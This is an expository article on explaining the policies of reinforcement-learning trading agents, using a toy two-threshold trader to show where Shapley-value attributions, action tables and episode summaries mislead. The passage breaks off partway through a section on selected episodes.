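# Explaining the policies of reinforcement-learning trading agents

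## What a trading policy is and what there is to explain

A reinforcement-learning trading agent is a computer program that decides what to buy and sell in a financial market, using a rule it learned by trial and error. Its developers choose which market data it receives, which trades it may make and how to score the results. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program over thousands of simulated or historical trading periods to raise the score. Researchers have trained such agents to trade a single instrument, to divide money among many, to buy or sell large blocks of shares without moving the price too much, and to offset the risk of options.

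Training usually produces a neural network, a formula with many fitted numbers. Anyone can feed it a market situation and see which order it returns, but a reader can learn almost nothing from the numbers themselves. This is true even of small networks. The option-hedging network that Zernikov (2026) trained in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* takes four inputs and returns one output, yet it has about 67,000 fitted numbers.

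Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to describe what an agent does in terms a person can check. Trading is a difficult case because each trade changes the position the agent holds when it makes its next decision.

### The vocabulary, on a trader with two thresholds

The *example trader* is an invented trader simple enough to work out by hand. Each morning it receives a signal x, a whole number from 1 to 10, with all ten values equally likely and independent of every earlier day. It is either long (it owns one unit of the asset) or flat (it owns nothing). It trades first, then holds its position through the day's price move. Being long that day earns x − 5.5 on average, being flat earns nothing, and each change of position costs 2. When flat, the trader buys if x is 8 or more. When long, it sells if x is 3 or less. Otherwise it keeps its position.

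The *state* is all the information the agent receives before it acts. Here it consists of the signal and the position the agent already holds, which gives twenty states. The *action* is what the agent does, which is to buy, sell or keep. The *reward* is the score for that step, here the day's profit after costs. The *policy* is the rule that gives the action in every state. The example trader's policy consists entirely of the two thresholds. Most published agents use a neural network instead. Some policies return a probability for each action, and the program then draws one action at random according to those probabilities.

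A *trajectory* is a sequence of states, actions and rewards produced by following a policy. If the example trader starts flat and the signals run 5, 9, 10, 5, 2, it stays flat, buys, keeps, keeps and sells, for average rewards of 0, 1.5, 4.5, −0.5 and −2. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, here 3.5. Most learning algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The signal was 5 on two of the five days, and the trader was flat on the first of those days and long on the second.

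The *value* V(s) of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent follows its policy. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a in that state and follows its policy afterwards. The *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average choice in that state, counting future rewards. If the example trader is long when the signal is 5, selling has an advantage of −1.5, since it costs 2 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. If it is flat when the signal is 10, not buying has an advantage of −2.5. The advantage matters for explaining a trader because, as Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) point out in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, buying or not buying makes little difference most of the time, when prices hardly move, but at a few moments the choice makes most of the profit.

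Finally, the *state distribution* is how often each state occurs when a given policy is trading. It depends partly on the policy, so the policy affects the situations in which we see it act. The example trader meets each of its twenty states on 5% of days. If it sold only on a signal of 1, it would start three quarters of its days long, and each long state would occur three times as often as each flat one, even though the market had not changed.

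### What the example trader earns

The table gives the trader's average profit after costs for every state.

| Signal | Starts the day flat | Starts the day long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stays flat, 0 | sells, −2 |
| 2 | stays flat, 0 | sells, −2 |
| 3 | stays flat, 0 | sells, −2 |
| 4 | stays flat, 0 | keeps, −1.5 |
| 5 | stays flat, 0 | keeps, −0.5 |
| 6 | stays flat, 0 | keeps, 0.5 |
| 7 | stays flat, 0 | keeps, 1.5 |
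| 8 | buys, 0.5 | keeps, 2.5 |
| 9 | buys, 1.5 | keeps, 3.5 |
| 10 | buys, 2.5 | keeps, 4.5 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Before costs, the trader earns 2.5 + 3.5 + 4.5 = 10.5 over the ten signals when it starts the day flat, and −1.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 2.5 + 3.5 + 4.5 = 10.5 when it starts long. Both average 1.05 a day. From either position, the trader switches on three of the ten signals, so costs average 0.3 × 2 = 0.60 a day, leaving 0.45 a day after costs.

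The equal averages also show that no other rule earns more in the long run. The trader can expect 0.45 a day from tomorrow onwards, whichever position it carries over, so today's choice affects only today's profit. Buying from flat is profitable when x − 5.5 exceeds the cost of 2, so when x is 8 or more. Selling is worthwhile when the expected loss exceeds 2, so when x is 3 or less. Departing from the rule on a single day therefore never raises expected profit, and by a standard result of dynamic programming, such a rule is optimal.

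This is also why a position is worth keeping on a middling signal. When the signal is 5, the trader expects to lose 0.5 by staying long, but selling would cost 2. Holding overnight saves the trader a purchase if tomorrow's signal is high and leaves it with a sale to make if the signal is low, and these two effects cancel out. A trader that ignored costs would be long on signals of 6 or more and flat otherwise. It would earn more before costs (1.25 a day), but it would trade every second day and keep only 0.25 a day.

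The rule in the toy example has a shape that also holds more generally. In *Optimal Trading with Linear Costs*, de Lataillade, Deremble and colleagues (2012) proved that a trader with a cap on its position and a cost proportional to the amount traded does best by switching between its two extreme positions when the signal crosses a threshold, and leaving the position alone in between. The threshold depends on how long signals last. Emschwiller, Petit and Bouchaud (2019), in *Optimal multi-asset trading with linear costs*, note that when signals are independent, as here, the predicted gain has to exceed the cost within the step. When signals persist, the threshold is lower, and over a broad middle range it is about (3/2 × Γψ²)^(1/3), where Γ is the cost per unit and ψ the size of the signal's daily shocks. With a cost of 2, shocks of 0.2 and a signal that takes around fifty days to fade, the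 threshold is 0.49. At that threshold, the trader will pay 2 for an expected gain of 0.49 today because it expects similar gains on many later days. An explanation that mentions only today's signal and cost would make the trade look like a mistake.

### What published agents see and do

Four tasks account for most of the cases worth knowing, and they differ in how far one decision really binds the next.

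In order-book trading, the agent watches an exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell. Dispoto and colleagues set out to explain an agent that sees the time, prices and volumes, and at each step goes long, flat or short (selling a unit it does not own, to profit from a fall in price). Its reward is its position times the next price change, with no trading costs. Because changing position is free, its previous position does not affect its best next choice. They report that a single iteration of their learning algorithm was enough, although only later iterations take future rewards into account. The agent is therefore close to a one-step forecaster, even though it is set up to make sequential decisions.

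Portfolio allocation is the task of dividing capital among assets. de la Rica Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca (2024), in *Explainable Post hoc Portfolio Management Financial Policy*, trained an agent on technical market data alone and explained its individual decisions while it was trading, so that investors could compare them with an investment policy. An investment policy is a set of requirements that people lay down for a portfolio. The comparison is useful because the agent's own policy is the rule it has learned, which can differ from those requirements.

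Order execution starts from a decision somebody else has taken, such as buying a large block of shares by a deadline. In *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models*, Espana, Hafsi and colleagues (2025) train an agent that observes the time, the inventory still to buy, the price and the depth of the book, and chooses how much to buy at each step. The agent is judged by implementation shortfall, the total paid minus what the whole block would have cost at the opening price. Buying fast pushes the price up, while buying slowly leaves the trader exposed to price moves. Each purchase changes both the inventory and the market itself, and so affects later decisions. Historical data cannot show how other traders would have reacted to orders that nobody sent, so the agent learns in a simulated order book, with settings fitted to France Télécom shares from 2010 to 2012. *Reinforcement Learning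 for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) covers selling, with a wider choice of actions. Its agent places and cancels orders, and must hold nothing at the end.

An option hedger tries to cancel risk. A call option is the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, so its value tends to rise and fall with the asset's, and its owner can offset much of that movement by selling some of the asset short. The hedge ratio is the amount to sell per option. Zernikov's agent takes as inputs the asset's forward price relative to the fixed price, the time left, its current hedge and the volatility implied by the option's market price. It sets a new hedge ratio every day for 21 trading days. Its reward is a constant minus a penalty proportional to the day's loss. Gains don't increase the reward, so it would be wrong to explain the agent as seeking profit. Zernikov also set trading costs to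 zero, so the current hedge has no effect on what any later hedge can earn, even though it is one of the inputs.

### An action, a result, a policy

An explanation of a trading agent may cover a single action, the agent's earnings, or the policy as a whole. The example trader sold on Tuesday because it was long and the signal was 2. It earns 0.45 a day because its position gains 1.05 and costs are 0.60. Its policy is a pair of thresholds with a gap between them. None of these explanations can replace another, so someone who knew why the trader sold on Tuesday still wouldn't know whether it makes money.

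Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, similarly distinguish behaviour, outcomes and predictions. They object that earlier work with Shapley values, which divide credit among inputs, often left unclear which of the three it was explaining. By "predictions" they mean the agent's own estimates of what it will earn, which are easy to mistake for results. Suppose the example trader had a network that forecast 0.60 a day. Tracing the 0.60 back to its inputs would explain the forecast, including its error, but not the 0.45. The same three authors had already argued in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) that credit scores for a value function describe it as a predictor and have no relation to the agent's performance or behaviour.

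"Result" also needs defining. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows that an outcome could be any consequence of what the agent does, but uses expected return, as most of the literature does. A trading firm will usually want more than an average. Other results include *turnover*, meaning how much the agent trades, and the loss in its worst month.

Topin and Veloso made the case for explaining whole policies as early as 2019, in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that explaining one decision at a time leaves out the actions that will follow, so a person overseeing the system cannot decide whether to trust it or judge its overall competence.

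Surveys of the field sort methods along related lines but disagree about where to place them. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use three classes. Feature importance explanations cover the immediate context of one action, and policy-level explanations summarise long-term behaviour. Learning-process explanations trace behaviour to the training experience or to parts of the task such as the reward; an example is "it holds on middling signals because every trade cost it 2". Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, instead sorts methods by what they explain, and counts 176 works on policies, 90 on single actions and 13 on particular sequences of events.

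The count for policies is large partly because of how the works are classified. It includes 88 works that build a readable policy, either from scratch or as a surrogate (a simpler imitation of the original). Milani and colleagues classify such work under feature importance because it shows which features drive each choice. Both classifications are defensible, since a readable rule explains single actions and, if it is short enough to understand as a whole, the policy too.

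The figure of 13 is the more worrying one for trading, because people so often ask about a single episode, such as what the agent did on a particular afternoon. It is also easy to read too much into an account of one episode. *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that hedges with both the underlying asset and a second option. Between February and May 2021, it held more of the option and less of the asset than the standard formula prescribes. This is one trajectory, and whether it is typical of the policy depends on what the agent does in other markets.

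Few of these methods have been tested with their intended users. Milani and colleagues found user studies in 12 of 49 papers, and Saulières found them in 55 of 238, so the share has stayed near a quarter while the literature has grown.

### Who asks what

The developer who built a trading agent, the risk manager who sets its limits, and the supervisor (the public authority that oversees the firm) have different concerns about it. Many of the questions that matter most to the risk manager and the supervisor are about the agent's policy, and some concern market conditions that have not yet occurred. Trading records are a poor guide to how the policy would act in those conditions, because they contain only the states it has visited.

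| Who asks | Question | Concerns | Answer for the example trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why did it sell on Tuesday? | Action | It was long on a signal of 2; keeping would have lost 3.5 on average, and selling cost 2 |
| Developer | Has it learned that trading costs money? | Policy | Yes: it never trades on signals from 4 to 7 |
| Developer | Could another rule earn more? | Result | No, 0.45 a day is the most available |
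| Risk manager | How much of the gross profit goes on costs? | Result | 0.60 of every 1.05 |
| Risk manager | How long does it hold a position? | Policy | 3.3 days on average with no upper limit; about 3% of positions last more than ten days |
| Supervisor | Why did it send this order? | Action | It was flat and the signal was 8 or more |
| Supervisor | In what conditions would it sell? | Policy | When it is long and the signal is 3 or less, and never otherwise |
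| Supervisor | Does it profit from forecasting prices or from moving them? | Result | From forecasting: its own trades leave the price alone |

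## Why scores for single inputs do not explain a sequence of trades

People often ask why a trading agent made a particular trade. A common answer is a *feature attribution*, which scores how much each input contributed to one output. These scores can explain a model that only makes forecasts reasonably well, but they work less well for a trading agent because one of its inputs, its current position, results from its own earlier decisions.

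### Shapley values and SHAP

Many attributions use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Beechey and colleagues illustrate it with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties can pass a vote together but none can alone, so the Shapley value gives each party one third of the credit.

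To find a player's share, imagine the players arriving one at a time. Note how much the result changes when that player arrives, and average over all possible orders of arrival. As a formula, the share of player i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of players, v(S) is the result the group S achieves without the others, and the sum runs over every group that leaves out player i. The fraction in front is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

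When we explain an agent, the players are its inputs and the result is one of its outputs, such as the probability of buying. Then v(S) is the output we would expect if we knew only the inputs in S. If we knew none of the inputs, we would expect the agent's average output, called the baseline. The scores always add up to the actual output minus the baseline. An input that never changes the output gets a score of zero, and two inputs with the same effect in every group get the same score. If an agent chooses at random between two policies, its scores are the average of the two policies' scores, weighted by the probability of choosing each policy. Shapley proved that no other way of sharing credit has all these properties.

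SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is Lundberg and Lee's 2017 adaptation of the idea to machine learning and the name of a widely used software package. An agent with 20 inputs has about a million groups of inputs, so the software usually estimates the scores.

### SHAP on portfolio agents

De la Rica Escudero and colleagues explained an agent that divides money between cash and five stocks: Apple, Visa, Alibaba, Adobe and Sony. They trained it on data from 2015 to 2017 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update, and let it trade from 2017 to 2018. Its twenty inputs are the opening, high, low and closing prices of each stock. Alongside SHAP they used LIME, which slightly alters the inputs of one decision, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. In one example, the agent put 21% of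 the money into Apple, and LIME attributed this mainly to the previous day's high for Visa and close for Alibaba.

Each of these scores applies to one allocation on one day. To illustrate their use, the researchers imagine an investor who sees that Alibaba's opening price raised Apple's weight, and then remembers good news about Alibaba that had lifted technology shares. An investor who remembers enough news could find a plausible story like this for almost any score. The researchers did not test whether the scores predict what the agent does on other days, and they leave studies with real investors to future work.

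Liu and Yang (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*, trained agents to set monthly weights for the 200 largest US stocks. The agents' inputs are *factors*, which summarise the returns of many stocks, such as the return of the whole market or of small companies relative to large ones. For every stock, a version of SHAP for neural networks scores each factor in each past month included in the agent's input. In April 2020 the Market factor had the highest score for the agent's holding of Oracle shares, and both Oracle and the market rose strongly that month. Liu and Yang conclude that the method "acts perfectly by putting weight on the Market factor".

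That conclusion doesn't follow, because the score measures how far past market returns pushed up the agent's weight for Oracle, while how much the portfolio stood to gain from a rise in the market depends on all 200 weights together. The Oracle scores also come from a version of the agent that uses five standard factors and returned 2.87% over the whole period from 2000 to 2020. The paper's main agent, which uses factors learned from 94 company characteristics, returned 24.58%.

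Other portfolio papers from 2025 use SHAP similarly. Raj (2025), in *Adaptive and Regime-Aware RL for Portfolio Optimization*, reports that the Treasury bill spread and recent volatility drove an agent's allocations, but gives no scores. Raj takes this as a sign that the agent had learned to tell calm markets from risky ones. However, the paper describes the agent as observing past asset returns and the estimated probabilities of different market conditions, and mentions neither the spread nor recent volatility among these inputs. The simulation also needs to be explained before the policy, because the agent's wealth in the same test reaches about 1.1 × 10¹², compared with 43 for an equal split of the money.

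In *SAMP-HDRL*, Ren, Abudurexiti and colleagues (2025) built a system in which one agent looks at the whole market and others divide money within groups of stocks. They report that SHAP reveals a "diversified + concentrated" pattern across the two layers. This comes closer to describing behaviour, but the portfolio weights would show more directly whether an agent spreads or concentrates its money.

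### A position the agent chose itself

The example trader is simple enough that its Shapley values can be computed exactly. Suppose it starts the day with a long position, the signal is 5, and it keeps the position. The output to explain is its long position at the end of the day.

| What an observer knows | Chance that the trader ends the day long |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| It starts the day long | 0.7 |
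| The signal is 5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 |

Learning the position first raises the chance by 0.2, and learning it after the signal raises it by 0.5, so the position's score is the average, 0.35. The signal adds nothing if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its score is 0.15. The baseline of 0.5 and the two scores add up to 1.

The arithmetic is right, but the explanation is circular, because it attributes holding the position to already holding it. A person wants to know how the trader came to be long, and today's inputs don't contain the answer. Signals from 4 to 7 leave the position unchanged, so the trader is long today because the last signal outside that range was high. That signal arrived yesterday with probability 0.6, the day before with probability 0.24, and earlier with probability 0.16.

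The scores also depend on how the developer labels the action. The same decision on the same day can be labelled "the trader keeps its position" instead of "the trader ends the day long". On a signal of 5, the trader keeps its position whether it is long or flat, and on average it keeps its position 70% of the time from either. With this label, the position therefore scores zero and the signal scores 0.3, from a baseline of 0.7. Portfolio weights correspond to the "ends the day long" label, and buy, sell or keep outputs correspond to the "keeps its position" label, so the position's scores are not comparable between agents that return these different outputs.

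Leaving the position out of the inputs removes the circularity, but then no score can be assigned to the position. For example, de la Rica Escudero and colleagues trained an agent whose twenty inputs are all prices. Such an agent also can't take into account what a trade from its current portfolio would cost.

### Credit across days

Scoring earlier signals one at a time can miss the ones that explain the trader's current position. Suppose the trader starts flat and the signals over four days are 9, 5, 8 and 5. It buys on the first day and is still long at the end. One way to score each signal is to replace it with a middling 5 and run the four days again. If the 9 is replaced, the trader buys on the 8 instead, and if the 8 is replaced, it is still long from the 9. Each signal therefore scores zero, even though replacing both the 9 and the 8 would leave the trader flat.

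Shapley values handle this better, with days as the players. In each ordering of the days, the first high signal added makes the trader long, and the other changes nothing. Each of the two comes first in half the orderings, so each scores one half, and the two 5s score zero.

This is a reasonable account of the final position, but dividing the profit in the same way would be a mistake. On average, the four days earn 1.5, −0.5, 2.5 and −0.5, for a total of 3. Suppose prices move as before, but the trader reads a 5 on the first day instead of the 9. It misses the first two days, pays 2 to buy on the third, and ends with nothing. If it misreads only the 8 on the third day, it is already long and still earns 3. If it misreads both, it never trades and earns nothing. The Shapley value therefore gives the whole profit to the first day's signal and none to the third day's, although the two signals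 share the credit for the final position equally.

Few published explanations of portfolio agents include this kind of calculation. It would take a lot of computation, because a trading year has about 250 days and so there are 2²⁵⁰ groups of days. Liu and Yang start with a separate score for each past month but then average them. The average no longer shows which month mattered, and a large positive score in one month can cancel a large negative one in another.

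### Correlated inputs and unrealistic substitutes

The four-day example replaced each removed signal with 5, and the result depends heavily on that choice. The table gives the Shapley values for the final position with three substitutes. In the last row, a new random draw from 1 to 10 replaces each removed signal.

| Substitute | Day 1: 9 | Day 2: 5 | Day 3: 8 | Day 4: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
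| Always 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random draw | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

With 2 as the substitute, replacing the last day's 5 makes the trader sell, so that signal gets half the credit because it is not a 2. The 9 on which the trader bought gets none. The scores in all three rows are calculated correctly, but they are answers to different questions. If a chart of scores doesn't name its substitute, readers can't tell which question was answered.

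Missing inputs are usually filled in with random draws, which causes problems when inputs depend on each other. According to Beechey and colleagues, the SHAP package fills in missing inputs as if they were independent. With daily prices, this can produce a day whose high is below its low. The score then depends partly on the network's allocation for that day, even though nothing in its training determines what that allocation should be. Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu (2026), in *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios*, raise the same concern about finance in general, where trading signals are often strongly related.

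Beechey and colleagues prefer the alternative, which is to draw the missing inputs only from states in which the known inputs also occur, but this has a drawback too. Suppose the example trader receives a third input, yesterday's signal, which its rule ignores. Yesterday's signal was 9, so the trader must have started today long, and today's signal is 5 again.

| Input | Score with independent draws | Score with draws from states that occur |
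|---|---|---|
| Starts the day long | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Today's signal is 5 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Yesterday's signal was 9 | 0 | 0.15 |

In the right-hand column, an input that the rule never uses gets as much credit as the position, because an observer who knows about the 9 can work out that the trader is long. In the left-hand column, the unused input correctly gets zero, but the calculation includes mornings when the trader starts flat after a 9, which never happen. The left-hand column is better for a developer who wants to know which inputs the network uses, and the right-hand column is better for someone who wants to know which information the decision reflects.

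Either way, the substitutes come from the states the agent visits, so the scores in one state depend on what the agent does in others. For example, the variant that sells only on a signal of 1 is therefore long three quarters of the time. On a signal of 5 it keeps a long position, as the original does, but the baseline rises to 0.75, the position's score falls from 0.35 to 0.20, and the signal's from 0.15 to 0.05.

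### Averaging the scores

Beechey and colleagues proved that, for explanations of behaviour, the plain average of the scores is always zero when taken over states in the proportions the agent usually visits them. This average therefore cannot describe the whole policy. Each score measures a departure from the agent's average behaviour, and the departures cancel out. In the example, the position's score is 0.35 when the trader is long on a middling signal and −0.35 when the trader is flat on one.

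Researchers often avoid this problem by dropping the minus signs, as Liu and Yang do for their portfolio-level chart. For the example trader, the average size of the scores is then 0.36 for the signal and 0.20 for the position. A trader with the reverse rule, which buys on signals of 3 or less and sells on signals of 8 or more, has the same averages. A bar chart of average importance would therefore look the same for both traders, even though the original earns 0.45 a day after costs and the reversed one loses 1.65.

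### Separate scores for behaviour, outcome and prediction

One way to address these difficulties is to specify more precisely what a score explains. Beechey and colleagues define separate sets of Shapley values for behaviour, outcomes and predictions, and v(S) has a different meaning in each.

For behaviour, v(S) is the probability of an action when the agent knows only the inputs in S. For outcomes, it is the return the agent would earn if it had to act on those inputs alone in the state being explained and acted normally everywhere else. For predictions, it is the best forecast of the return that an observer could make from those inputs while the agent acts on full information. The table applies all three to the example trader when it is long on a signal of 5. As before, today's choice affects only today's profit.

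| What the scores explain | Nothing known | Position | Signal | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: chance of ending the day long | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Outcome: today's expected profit | −1.25 | 0.525 | 0.225 | −0.5 |
| Prediction: forecast of today's profit | 0.45 | −0.125 | −0.825 | −0.5 |

A trader that knew neither input would sell half the time, at a cost of 2, and would lose 1.25 on average. Knowing its position helps it avoid this loss, so the position gets positive credit for the outcome. A forecaster that learned the same position would slightly lower its prediction, because being long on a signal of 5 is worse than being flat. Anyone who presented the third row as the reason for the trade would therefore get the sign wrong.

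Beechey and colleagues give a starker example from noughts and crosses. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the forecast is a draw whatever the board looks like, and every square gets a prediction score of zero. In a position where the agent must block or lose, most of the credit in the outcome scores goes to the opponent's two marks, which is where a human player would look.

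Outcome scores also reflect how much is at stake. When the example trader is long, its behaviour scores are the same on every signal from 4 to 7, because it keeps its position on all of them. But selling instead of keeping would cost it only 0.5 on a 4 and 3.5 on a 7, so the position's outcome score rises from 0.175 to 1.225. This makes outcome scores an improvement over behaviour scores for a trader whose profit depends on a few important moments.

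Exact computation is feasible only for small problems. The largest example that Beechey and colleagues solve is a version of Minesweeper with 16 inputs and about 175,000 states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to estimate the scores with neural networks. One network learns to reproduce the agent's action probabilities while some of its inputs are hidden at random. Different states look alike once inputs are hidden, so the network can at best return the average over those states, which is v(S). A second network learns to return the scores for all inputs at once, and a final correction makes them sum to the required total. The same trained networks work for every state, so a new explanation needs no new search through groups of inputs.

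Outcomes are the hardest of the three to estimate, because each combination of a state and a group of hidden inputs defines a slightly different agent with its own expected return. The method trains one network to estimate all these returns. But the training data must include cases where an agent acts on partial information, and records of the original agent may contain few of them. The alternative is to collect new data by running the agent with some inputs hidden. A trading firm would do this in a simulator, and the scores can be no more accurate than the simulator's model of how the market would have responded.

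Separate definitions make it clear what a score refers to, but they don't remove the circularity. In the table above, the position still gets more than twice as much credit for the outcome as the signal, and neither score identifies the day the trader bought.

### From portfolio weights to the Sharpe ratio

Liang and colleagues instead study how each input affects the financial result of a whole period of trading. Their two allocation models, a set of boosted decision trees and a neural network, are not reinforcement-learning agents. They trained both directly to maximise the Sharpe ratio (the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation) after trading costs of 0.05% of the amount traded. The models take positions that profit if unusual moves in a stock's price reverse. They use 18 inputs and trade 346 large US stocks from 2006 to 2024.

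The method multiplies an input by a number λ, which is normally 1, and measures how fast a result changes when λ moves slightly away from 1. SHAP estimates the effect on the portfolio weights. The chain rule then gives the effect on turnover, daily returns, average return and volatility, and finally the Sharpe ratio.

Turnover is the sum of all changes in weights from one day to the next, so an input's contribution to turnover depends on how much its effect on the weights changes between days. An input that pushes a stock's weight up by the same amount every day adds nothing to turnover, even if the push is large, while an input with a small effect that keeps changing direction can lead to high trading costs. The contribution to net return is the contribution to gross return minus the cost rate times the contribution to turnover.

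Trading costs change which inputs look valuable. For the neural network, 13 of the 18 inputs improve the Sharpe ratio before costs, but only 6 do after costs. Two inputs, based on a stock's latest and predicted unexplained returns, help before costs but are the most harmful after costs. Ordinary SHAP scores for the portfolio weights would not have revealed this, because both inputs have only a modest effect on those weights.

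Liang and colleagues checked their scores against direct estimates of the Shapley values for the Sharpe ratio. The correlation was about 0.76 for the trees and 0.90 for the neural network, so the scores are a reasonable approximation. It is less certain that they reflect anything lasting. Between 7% and 10% of the yearly scores were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Contributions to turnover were very stable from year to year, with median correlations of 0.94 for the trees and 0.99 for the network. Contributions to the Sharpe ratio after costs were much less stable, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.22.

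They then used the scores to change the portfolios. Before each trading year, they strengthened the inputs that had helped the Sharpe ratio after costs and weakened those that had hurt it, without retraining the models. As these adjustments accumulated over the years, the neural network's Sharpe ratio after costs rose from 0.575 to 0.825, and its daily turnover fell from 26.7% to 13.0% of the portfolio. This is stronger evidence than a plausible story, because changes based on the scores had the intended effect on later data. But the Sharpe ratio before costs fell from 1.31 to 1.15, so the whole gain came from trading less. The comparison is with the unadjusted portfolio, and a simple limit on turnover might have achieved much of the same gain. The trees' Sharpe ratio after costs rose from 0.618 to only 0.664 with their own scores, but to 0.756 with an average of both models' scores.

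Applying this to a reinforcement-learning agent would take more work. In these models, the day's signals determine the day's weights, and yesterday's portfolio affects only the cost of trading into the new one. If the agent's position is also an input, a small change today alters tomorrow's input and therefore tomorrow's trade, and so on until a later trade removes the difference. The calculation would have to follow this effect through the policy day by day. It would also fail for an agent with sharp thresholds, like the example trader, because a tiny change in the signal either has no effect or reverses a whole trade.

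### What attribution is good for

Scores for single inputs are most informative when they are zero. If the example trader ignored costs, its choice would depend on the signal alone, and with independent draws its position would score exactly zero in every state. If a developer found this in an agent that pays to trade, they would know the agent had failed to learn something important. A score above zero is weaker evidence because it shows that the agent uses its position, but not that it uses it well. The same check can also reveal that an agent uses an input it should ignore, such as a row number left in the data by mistake.

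Attribution is also more complete in tasks where one decision hardly affects the next, such as the cost-free order-book task of Dispoto and colleagues. The substitutes must still be chosen carefully, but it matters little that the scores leave out earlier trades.

Elsewhere, the scores are best treated as suggestions about what to check. Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values do not reveal causes or the agent's internal reasoning, and admit that in an earlier paper they swapped two terms and misread some of their scores. In Minesweeper, they noticed that unopened squares hiding mines had negative outcome scores, and guessed that a square being unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. They tested this by computing another set of scores, which supported the guess. A trading agent often allows a simpler check. If one infers from the scores that the example trader keeps its position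 on a 5 because it is long, one can give the policy a 5 with a flat position and see that it keeps that position too.

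## Summarising what the agent does: action tables, selected episodes and policy graphs

Testing a policy on one invented state at a time soon becomes impractical, because even a small trading agent can encounter thousands of states. A summary covers many states at once but omits most of the detail. A table of average actions is the easiest summary to produce. Selected episodes and policy graphs take more work, but they can show how one trade leads to the next.

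### Tables and maps of actions

To make an action table, a developer runs the policy for many episodes, picks one or two inputs, divides their values into ranges called bins, and averages the agent's actions within each bin. With two inputs, such as inventory and time left, the developer can draw the table as a coloured map.

Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a market maker, a trader that keeps both buy and sell offers in the order book and earns the gap between their prices. Every 30 seconds for ten minutes, it divides its lots (units of trade) among the three best prices on each side of a simulated book. On average over 10,000 test episodes, it places nearly the same volume on the buy and sell sides, which makes it look as though its inventory has no effect on its orders.

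The agent does respond to its inventory, but its behaviour when long and when short largely cancels out in the overall average. For a version with two lots to place, Cheridito and Weiss averaged only over moments when the agent already held one lot or more. In those moments, it put most of its volume on the selling side.

The tilt towards selling is weaker in the large version, which has 20 lots to place, but the two results are hard to compare. Both use the bin "at least half the lots", which includes every long position for the small version but only positions of ten lots or more for the large one. The large version's inventory usually stays within about six lots of zero, so its average describes unusual moments. The tables also record orders, not trades, and in the hardest of the three simulated markets, other traders filled only 44% of the volume that the large version placed.

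A summary of the example trader's policy depends heavily on how the signals are binned. If a purchase counts as +1 and a sale as −1, the trader's average action is +0.3 when flat, −0.3 when long, and zero overall. Here is the same policy with the signals binned in three ways.

| Bins for the signal | Chance of buying when flat | Chance of selling when long |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5, 6–10 | 0%, 60% | 60%, 0% |
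| 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8, 9–10 | 0%, 0%, 0%, 50%, 100% | 100%, 50%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 1–3, 4–7, 8–10 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 100%, 0%, 0% |

The first row hides the middle range in which the trader never trades, and makes the trader appear to act at random sometimes. The second suggests that the trader gradually becomes more likely to buy as the signal rises. Only the third is right, but choosing its bins requires already knowing the rule. However, if a policy never randomises, any figure other than 0% or 100% means that the bin mixes states the agent treats differently. The developer should then move the edges of the bin or add another input.

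A map of two inputs can either average over the remaining inputs or hold them at fixed values. Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, call the first a projection and the second a slice. The market-making averages are projections. Espana and colleagues published slices for their order-execution agent, plotting the expected return of each action against inventory and time left, with the price at its opening level and the volumes on offer at their averages. Expected costs rise with the inventory still to buy and as the deadline approaches.

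These slices are drawn at average volumes, so they cannot show how the agent uses the volume inputs that gave it its advantage. An earlier version without those inputs had an average cost of 0.386, slightly worse than the 0.365 of a schedule that buys equal amounts at regular intervals. When Espana and colleagues added the volume offered for sale as an input, the agent's cost fell to 0.325, and adding the volume that others wanted to buy reduced it to 0.290. Maps come closest to a full description when few inputs matter, as with Zernikov's option hedger.

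Averaging over time can mislead in the same way. The time the execution agent takes to finish varies widely between episodes. Even among episodes of the same length, the gaps between purchases differ a great deal because the agent waits for good opportunities. Its average inventory still falls in almost a straight line, and Espana and colleagues warn readers not to conclude from this that the agent follows a fixed schedule.

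### Selected episodes

An action table mixes moments from different days, so it loses the sequence of trades, which an episode summary keeps. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) defines such a summary as k clips, each containing l consecutive states and the actions taken in them. The main difficulty is choosing the clips.

HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, chooses them by importance. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives the formula:

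I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

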